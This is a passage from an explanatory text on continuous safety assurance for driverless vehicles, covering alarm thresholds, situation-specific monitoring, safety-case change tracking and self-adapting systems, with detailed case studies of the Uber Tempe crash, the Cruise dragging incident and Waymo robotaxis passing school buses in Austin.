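The 1.4% figure holds only if the company chose the 5,000 km stretch beforehand. A fleet that drives a million kilometres completes 200 stretches of that length, and about three of them will contain three or more stops even if nothing is wrong. An analyst who calculates the probability of such a cluster only after noticing it will overestimate the evidence of a problem.

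A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. The following table assumes that the company checks each block of 10,000 km separately, and that the true rate then triples:

| Stops in a block that raise the alarm | One false alarm per | Average distance before a real alarm | Stops by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 km | 17,000 km | 5 |
| 4 | 530,000 km | 28,000 km | 9 |
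| 5 | 2.7 million km | 54,000 km | 16 |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst only has to spend an afternoon reviewing the recordings, a false alarm every 125,000 km is acceptable. If the company takes its cars off the road, it may prefer to wait for five stops. It can also use both thresholds, one to start a review and the other to restrict driving. Herd and Heinemann similarly suggest that operators could act only when a drop in confidence persists over a minimum window of evidence, so that they don't keep switching restrictions on and off.

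False alarms also increase with the number of indicators. With fifty independent indicators, each with an 8% chance of a false alarm per 10,000 km block, the company can expect four false alarms per block.

A company should investigate as soon as somebody is badly hurt, without waiting for more cases. Suppose a claim allows one death per 100 million km, and a pedestrian dies after the fleet has driven 2 million. At the permitted rate, the chance of a death that early is about 2%, which is already suspicious. But the company should investigate even if the chance were 50%, because waiting for three deaths would mean accepting two more. One well-recorded crash can also be enough to refute a claim. For example, the claim that the car always stops after hitting a person is false if it drove on once.

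### Finding the conditions in which a claim fails

Engineers can respond more precisely if they know where a problem occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate opinion for each. They tried this with a detector on validation images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. For people, the results included:

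| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall of 65.3% is very precise, but it is almost no guide to recall in fog, where the detector found 5 of 22 people. A sample of 22 is too small to establish the recall in fog, but it is large enough to justify an alarm. If the true recall were 65% and each person were an independent trial, a result this poor would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples, although people in the same image are not independent. The company could stop driving in fog at dawn and dusk, or first collect more images in those conditions, without changing its operation on clear days.

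Herd and colleagues also account for uncertainty about the car's situation. If the car's software gives an 80% probability of rain and 20% of dry weather, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in the record for rain and 0.2 in the record for dry weather. This handles the uncertainty only up to a point. When they deliberately filed clear-day results under fog, the detector's record in fog improved. Even a little misfiled data had a visible effect because there was so little real fog data to dilute it. A sensor that mistakes clear weather for fog could therefore hide the detector's poor performance in fog.

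There are other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. The number of situations multiplies with each condition, so ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have nearly empty records. CUBICS never discounts old evidence, so years of good results can outweigh a recent decline, much as the old test record outweighed three new collisions in the second section. The combined estimate also assumes that the list of situations is complete. If the list omits scooters, the failures they cause will be recorded under "clear, daytime".

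### Tracing a change through the argument

Once a company knows what has changed, it has to find every part of the safety case that depended on it. People searching a large safety case by hand will miss some. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) attach searchable tags to each piece of evidence and assumption, and store them in a database. Where possible, they also write the assumptions as formulas that a computer can check.

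In one example, a driverless vehicle carries goods around a factory and brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case states that false detections affect only performance, not safety. This is true only if any vehicle behind keeps far enough back to stop in time. The formula therefore specifies that if the gap between the two vehicles is at least the braking distance of the one behind, and the camera detects something that isn't there, the gap stays above zero while the factory vehicle brakes. The formula's tags include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory buys heavier forklifts, an engineer can search for "braking distance", find this formula, and have the computer evaluate it with the forklifts' braking distance.

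Cheng and colleagues grade changes by how much work they cause. In the easiest case, all the evidence still holds, and engineers only update the stored values and perhaps repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. In harder cases, some evidence fails, but the team can restore it, for instance by collecting more data. The hardest changes do not fit the structure of the argument, so people probably have to rework it.

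What the search finds depends on how well somebody chose the tags. After the council admits scooters, a search for "speed" would find the delivery robot's assumption about joggers and the report on its braking trials. It would miss the 20,000 test images if they were tagged only "person" and "detection", even though they no longer represent the street either.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how software would automatically reopen a claim. Some monitors check assumptions, for example about sensor data, and others track a confidence score for a claim. If an assumption fails, or the score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as "Reopened" and attaches the log. Engineers then collect the logs, incident reports and recent software changes, and classify each affected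 claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they decide whether to replace the evidence with a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They set priorities by how critical the claim is for safety and how much the new evidence would cost.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. They applied it to a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one limit and stops when it passes a higher one. When engineers edit a property the robot must satisfy, such as staying out of forbidden zones, the software repeats the mathematical analysis and generates a new argument from the results. This saves copying and prevents mistakes. But the argument contains one sub-claim for each property an engineer wrote, so regenerating it cannot add a hazard the engineers left out.

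### How much a system may change without human review

Some systems adjust their own behaviour during operation, which can invalidate the safety argument just as a change in the street can. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) also uses the example of a delivery robot, which can no longer find the pavement edge after a city paints some edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones. A robot that could switch to other settings, or learn new ones, might stay in service. The question is what its makers must show before they let it make such changes.

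Diemert and Weber distinguish four types of adaptation, and illustrate each with a water heater that becomes dangerous if its water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds:

- Type 0 adaptations don't affect safety. The heater can adjust its controls freely because an independent device cuts the power and closes a valve if the water gets too hot. The safety case has to show that the device really is independent.
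- With Type I, the heater chooses among ten settings, and engineers have shown in advance that each is safe in all the conditions the heater is designed for.
- With Type II, some settings are safe only under extra conditions. One suits fast-flowing water below 2 °C, so the heater measures its supply for a long period before using that setting, and then records the new condition in its safety case.
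- With Type III, nobody has listed the settings. The heater retrains a neural network, tests it in a set of simulations, installs it if it passes, and adds the results to the safety case itself.

With Types I and II, people have reviewed every setting before release. A Type II heater must also check conditions those people specified, and that check can go wrong, for example when the water warms up in spring. The Type II safety case must therefore show that the heater handles such a change safely or that the change is sufficiently unlikely. Type II adaptations may only add restrictions.

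Type III is harder to defend, because nobody has examined the network that is now in control, and the simulations contain only situations that the designers included. Diemert and Weber use SPIs to make up for some of this. One SPI measures how long the water has been above 85.5 °C, or within 5% of the limit. If the total exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, the heater performs a fail-safe action and resets its controller.

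This arrangement suits a heater, where one thermometer measures the hazard and a reset is harmless. A pedestrian detector has no such instrument, because it can't count the people it has missed. If it retrained itself in the street and then approved the result, its errors could affect both the training and the approval.

It seems reasonable to let systems restrict themselves automatically but to require human review before they lift a restriction. A robot that wrongly enters a street can injure somebody, which is worse than missing some deliveries because it wrongly avoided one. Abeywickrama and colleagues make a related distinction, in which automation can handle low-impact claims and people deal with high-stakes ones.

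### What nobody thought to measure

The delivery company's SPIs would have flagged the scooters on the first day, because the robot would have tracked somebody moving at 20 km/h, above the limit of 11 km/h. This works only because the engineers had written down their assumption about joggers and given it an indicator, which they can't do for an assumption they don't know they are making.

Suppose the robot meets a woman in a wheelchair who is crossing the road towards the only ramp onto the pavement. It stops at the top of the ramp, so she can't get past and has to wait in the traffic. Every indicator in the table records a success, because the robot detected a person, stopped within a metre and touched nobody. No claim in the safety case covers people whom the robot endangers by standing still.

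Outcome measures help a little because they don't require a list of causes. An indicator that counts all injuries near the robot, even those where the robot touched no one, would include the woman if a car hit her. It would be better to detect the problem before anyone is hurt, and there are several ways to do so.

One monitor is a count of surprises, meaning encounters that fit no existing category. Staff can count them when they review the robot's recordings. If they used to find 12 in every 10,000 encounters and scooters then come to make up one encounter in 20, the count rises to about 500. The Good-Turing estimate barely moved in this situation. But the count stays at 12 if software does the sorting and files every scooter rider as a pedestrian. It also falls again as soon as somebody creates a category for scooters, although they are no less dangerous.

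Near misses are usually more common than collisions, so they provide evidence earlier. Cheng and colleagues list near-collisions among the events that should start an analysis, along with alarms from out-of-distribution detectors. But a robot can record a near miss only with something it has detected. If it fails to detect a scooter that swerves around it, its log will show an uneventful trip. An independent camera might capture the near miss, or a remote operator watching the video might notice it.

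Complaints come from people who don't share the developers' categories. The woman in the wheelchair knows what went wrong and can report it the same day. The number of complaints is a poor measure of risk, since many people won't know whom to call and others will complain about robots in general. A company should read complaints for new kinds of problem before it counts them. Someone must also be able to turn a complaint into an objection to the safety case. If customer service closes it with an apology, the engineers may never hear of it.

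Reports from outside the company can reveal a problem before its own system encounters it. Cheng and colleagues include public incident reports and changes in regulations among their sources. The delivery company could read the council's agenda, or learn that another firm's robot had blocked a ramp in another city. Where the law requires companies to report incidents and the reports are public, competitors can learn from them.

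A company can also monitor the quality of its indicators. In 2024, Daniel Ratiu and colleagues proposed "meta-SPIs", which act as defeaters against the claim that the indicators are good enough. A simple version would check, after each serious event, whether any leading indicator had given a warning. If four out of five serious events came without a warning, the company is measuring the wrong things, even if every indicator is within its threshold.

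## Two pedestrian crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Two American companies discovered hazards missing from their safety analyses only after their cars had hit someone. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco in October 2023. Investigators reconstructed both crashes to fractions of a second, so it is possible to ask whether either company could have found the gap earlier.

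### A woman pushing a bicycle

Uber was testing its driving software in a Volvo, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). A woman, whom KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, at a place without a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

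| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
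| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane, but it assigned unknown objects no goal and so treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The sensors detected Herzberg all the way across the road, but the software never used enough of that record to predict that she would keep walking.

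The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit, which was about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, to let the software check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it without braking.

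After the pause, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should follow. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

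### The missing category and the distracted operator

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. That evening, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

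The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointing at operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

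These supervision failures are separate from the missing category. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, but the software still could not have predicted her path. Software that allowed for people crossing mid-block could have braked even while the operator was looking at her phone. In a safety case, the distraction would contradict an assumption about the operator, and the missing category would undermine the claim that the developers had identified the hazards. A company that fixed only the supervision would still have had no good argument for removing the operator later.

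### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The new software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation result is good evidence that Uber had fixed the known problem,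 but much weaker evidence that the software could handle a problem Uber had not yet found.

Adding the goal of crossing to path prediction fills one missing category. Keeping earlier positions is a more general change. It helps even when the system lacks the right category, because something that has moved steadily towards the car's lane will probably continue, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or an animal.

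Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It published a voluntary safety self-assessment in November 2018 and a safety case framework in Goal Structuring Notation in 2019. The top-level claim was that its vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the framework divided this into claims that they were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The "continuously improving" claim made lessons from the road part of the argument. Uber had tested without a formal safety plan, so publishing the framework was closer to starting a first safety case than to reopening one.

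### A pedestrian thrown into a robotaxi's path

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. After the crash there, Cruise (2024) released redacted versions of two reviews it had commissioned, a legal review by the firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical review by the consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the reviews' timelines and draws the safety lessons that the reviewers had left out of their scope.

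On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

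The Nissan then hit her, and its driver later fled. The remaining events, timed from the robotaxi's own impact, were:

- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hits the woman. The robotaxi's software had predicted a path for each of them but had not considered that they might collide.
- 2.0 seconds before: the software stops tracking her continuously.
- 0.78 seconds before: she lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead.
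- 0.25 seconds before: the software sends commands to brake and steer.
- Impact: the robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds after: it comes to a stop with her underneath.
- 1.83 seconds after: it starts moving again.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it, but it also calculated that a robotaxi that requested braking as the woman landed in the lane would have narrowly missed her. Koopman objects that Exponent compares the car with a human or a machine depending on which makes the car look better. He adds that a person being hit in the next lane is reason enough to treat the situation as dangerous.

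Few dispute what the car did next. Exponent judged that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### The assumption behind pulling over

A car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, so Cruise programmed its robotaxis, in many cases, to pull over after a collision. The intended result is called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that, despite the name, the standard definition describes only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the safest option available.

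According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. On 2 October, the software used an inaccurate position for the woman and registered a side impact, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Even after that choice, the car could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so it drove on to look for a place to stop.

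The manoeuvre therefore relied on the assumption that the software could almost instantly determine what the car had hit and where that person now was. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving, too short for anyone to check. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

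Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was harm without a fault in the sense of ISO 21448. The performance insufficiency was that the software could not reliably locate a person close to or under the car. The triggering condition was a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. The software handled unknown objects more cautiously than Uber's had. It treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person, so it braked for the woman after it had stopped recognising her. The failure was in a measure meant to reduce risk after a crash.

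Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves again. He also wants it to wait briefly for remote staff. This would block lanes more often. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design.

### Three weeks until the fleet stopped

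Some people knew about the dragging almost at once. Remote staff in Arizona had seen the woman on the bonnet and the car pulling over, and a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. Cruise's crisis team learned of it only at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer worked it out from the car's data. By the time Cruise met its regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew.

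That afternoon, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise continued to investigate and re-examine its evidence without restricting operation.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, citing the suspension and a new estimate of the risk among its reasons.

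By then, the dispute was also about what Cruise had disclosed. On 3 October, its staff had briefed the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions, and they did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked whether the software or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. In notes from Cruise's preparation, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

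Journalists got a video that ended around the moment of impact. Cruise's press team kept telling them the car had stopped immediately, even after senior members of the team knew it had moved again. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead its regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, responding to what he called a preliminary report, noted that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's (Smith, 2024).

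The omission delayed learning because an official who believed that the car hit the woman and stopped would ask about the Nissan and the braking, but would have no reason to ask about the pull-over. If other robotaxi companies had known, they could have checked their own post-crash manoeuvres the next morning. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a *Forbes* article on 6 October, which relied on a local politician. Cruise showed the DMV the full video again in mid-October, this time without the earlier trouble.

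Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to disclose led to the shutdown more than the crash itself did. If he is right, Cruise might have kept its permits by being more candid, and the same software might have stayed on the road longer.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It first installed the update in test cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting driverless operations.

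The recall covered only what the car does after a collision. It did not address the car's acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk, its failure to react to the Nissan's collision, or its failure to keep tracking the woman. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, and in each the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 without ruling on whether the cars were careful enough, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations.

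### Unforeseeable, or not looked for?

A gap in a safety case is unforeseeable if nobody could have found it with the knowledge available at the time. Often, though, the knowledge exists but nobody asks how it applies to the design. Hindsight makes these two kinds of gap easy to confuse, so the evidence used to tell them apart has to date from before the crash.

There is strong evidence that Uber knew about the risk of jaywalking pedestrians before the Tempe crash. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies and taught them to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while the car was driving itself. Uber as a whole therefore did not face ontological uncertainty, even if the software's model lacked something relevant. The designers may even have known about this limitation and counted on the operator to cover it. NTSB called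 it an anticipated risk that Uber had failed to manage.

The San Francisco case is less clear, because few people would have predicted this chain of events. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". But a safety analysis only had to cover the possibility that someone was under the car when it pulled over, however they got there. NTSB had already reported publicly in 2019 that the impact in Tempe pushed Herzberg under the car, which carried her along, and that she came to rest 75 feet away.

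Cruise's designers had thought about injured pedestrians, since the software could also respond to a collision by remaining stopped. They seem to have neglected the possibility that it would select the wrong response. Safety analysts routinely ask what happens when a component's output is wrong, so this also looks like a gap that nobody looked for. But the published reviews don't evaluate Cruise's safety processes, and Cruise's analysts may have considered the possibility and judged it too unlikely to matter.

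Any accident can be called foreseeable if the description is vague enough, so safety analysts should aim for descriptions that cover many possible accidents and still suggest a test or a safeguard. "Something unexpected may happen after a crash" would have covered the San Francisco accident, but it is too vague to act on. "Someone may be under the car" is also general, but an engineer can act on it, for example by adding a sensor or making the car wait for a remote operator.

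### Would more test miles have helped?

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times and had already encountered people crossing mid-block, so the company had the experience it needed to find the problem. A count of crashes would not have revealed the problem, because it would have left out any collision that an attentive operator prevented by braking for a jaywalker. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian.

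Uber could have learned more from the same test miles. It could have replayed each takeover in simulation to see what the software would have done alone. It could also have used a safety performance indicator to track how often the software changed an object's classification, which would have pointed to the lost positions before a crash.

For San Francisco, Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. (NHTSA later counted three collisions with injuries to pedestrians, perhaps because its data covered different driving.) If such events are independent, the probability of at least one in five million miles lies between these values:

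1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 5%

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%

So the fleet was more likely than not to reach that distance without encountering the problem. By the rule of three, it would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering it. Discovering the problem on public roads without a safety driver would also have meant injuring someone. A closed-track test with a dummy could have revealed it far sooner, if someone had thought to lay the dummy in front of the bumper.

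By the same estimate, if the cars drove 200,000 miles (an invented figure) in the three weeks after Vogt decided to keep the fleet running, the chance of a second such crash was between about 0.2% and 2%. The risk may have been small, but Cruise did not have the estimate until 26 October, the day it decided to ground the fleet. On 3 October, it knew that its cars could drive off with a person underneath, but not how often that might happen. If it was unwilling to ground the fleet then, it could have looked for a way to keep the cars still after any collision until a remote operator had checked, though this would have blocked some lanes.

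## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Uber and Cruise had each left a hazard out of their safety analyses, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had considered school buses. Its software had a category for them, and Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars in Austin still passed such buses at least 26 times between August 2025 and March 2026, though none of them caused a collision. The cars failed to apply a known rule to a known object, and they kept failing after Waymo had found a cause and fixed it.

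### Nineteen violations and a fix

In 2024, the Austin Independent School District (ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film cars that pass a bus illegally so that their owners can be ticketed, which gave the district a record that didn't depend on Waymo's sensors. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Waymo's first 19 violations happened between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November.

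In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, based on one media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

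Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month, after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains it. The cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

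On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It wrote to the district on 5 November to say that updates were in place.

Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had at first also rejected the view that its cars threatened students.

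The five late violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district suggested. The last happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

### Two rules in the wrong order

In ISO 21448's terms, this looks like a weakness in the specification. A rule about keeping out of the way could override a rule about staying stopped, although each was sensible by itself. The triggering condition was a school bus that seemed to need the space where the car was stopped. The engineers had to change which rule took precedence, which is roughly how Waymo describes the fix, but they did not have to extend their model of the world.

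This kind of fault is also much easier to look for than the one in San Francisco, where Cruise's analysts would have had to imagine a person under the car. Waymo could have replayed recorded encounters with school buses on each new release and checked whether the car ever moved while the stop arm was out. Such a test would have been especially useful because the release is dated one day after Austin's schools reopened, so any road testing over the summer probably included few loading buses.

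Waymo's explanation covered only some of the incidents that happened before the fix. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among the 12.

### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district's police chief concluded that the changes had not resolved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

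Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the fix by 17 November, so it did not change how they drove. The chronology in the filing lists citations only up to 14 November and omits the new violation.

Early that month, Waymo also took two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

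NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the best-documented incident, which happened on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up students on a wide, undivided street, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

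The car had stopped correctly and sent a relevant question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Nothing in these findings points to the defect that Waymo had recalled. If the safety case relied on remote assistance as a safeguard at school buses, it needed a claim that assistants recognise an active stop signal, and that claim was false here.

Austin's count, put together from the district's figures and press reports, runs as follows:

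| Period | State of the fix | Known violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 |
| After the letter of 5 November, to 14 November | Reaching the cars in stages | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 25 March 2026 | On all cars | At least 7 |
| April to early November 2026 | On all cars | No citations, according to Waymo |

The fix seems to have helped. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before it was complete and one every two weeks over the roughly 14 school weeks from then to late March, a drop of about two thirds. At that lower rate, Waymo could have expected around ten more citations in the school weeks from April to early November. It reports none, so something probably improved again.

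That improvement may not have come from the software. In August 2026 the district switched its high-school pickups to hub stops (Aldis, 2026, *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*), and this may have changed how often cars meet a stopped bus.

### Which event should have reopened the argument?

If Waymo claimed in its safety case that its cars always wait until a school bus retracts its stop arm, the first known violation, on 22 September, disproved the claim. Few companies would make such an absolute claim about city driving. If Waymo claimed instead that its cars pass fewer stopped school buses than human drivers do, one incident is weak evidence against the claim, but still a good reason to search the fleet's recordings for others.

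A pattern is better evidence, and Waymo did react to one. Its engineers noticed the rising rate of these incidents and found a defect within weeks, which is how a safety performance indicator is meant to work. But its chronology records no restriction on driving in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the rollout.

The violation of 1 December should have counted for more than any of the 19 before it. By then the safety case depended on new reasoning, which was that the cars had driven on because their software wrongly determined that they were in the way, and that the update would keep them stopped by preventing this error. When a car with the update passed a bus, it meant that either the update did not work in all circumstances or the cars also passed buses for some other reason. The violation also cast doubt on Waymo's validation, because the updated software had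 passed it and then failed on the road.

If the failures recur after a fix, they therefore contradict the company's account of the cause as well as the original claim. With an incomplete explanation, the company can't predict even roughly where and when its cars will fail next. It then can't restrict them there, so it has less reason to keep operating while it investigates.

One can object, with some justification, that no fix removes every failure and that a company that reopened its safety case after every remaining incident would never finish. Waymo spoke of "material improvement", which is compatible with a few later violations. The school district was arguing about a different claim, because it wanted a guarantee, which a single violation would break.

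Waymo could have settled part of this in advance by writing down how many violations it expected after the fix, and over what period. Exceeding that number would then have counted against the fix, by the same arithmetic as any other alarm threshold. Seven incidents are also few enough to investigate individually. This is worth doing because a count alone would have hidden that a person in Michigan was the immediate cause of the January incident.

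### Waymo's reasons for driving on

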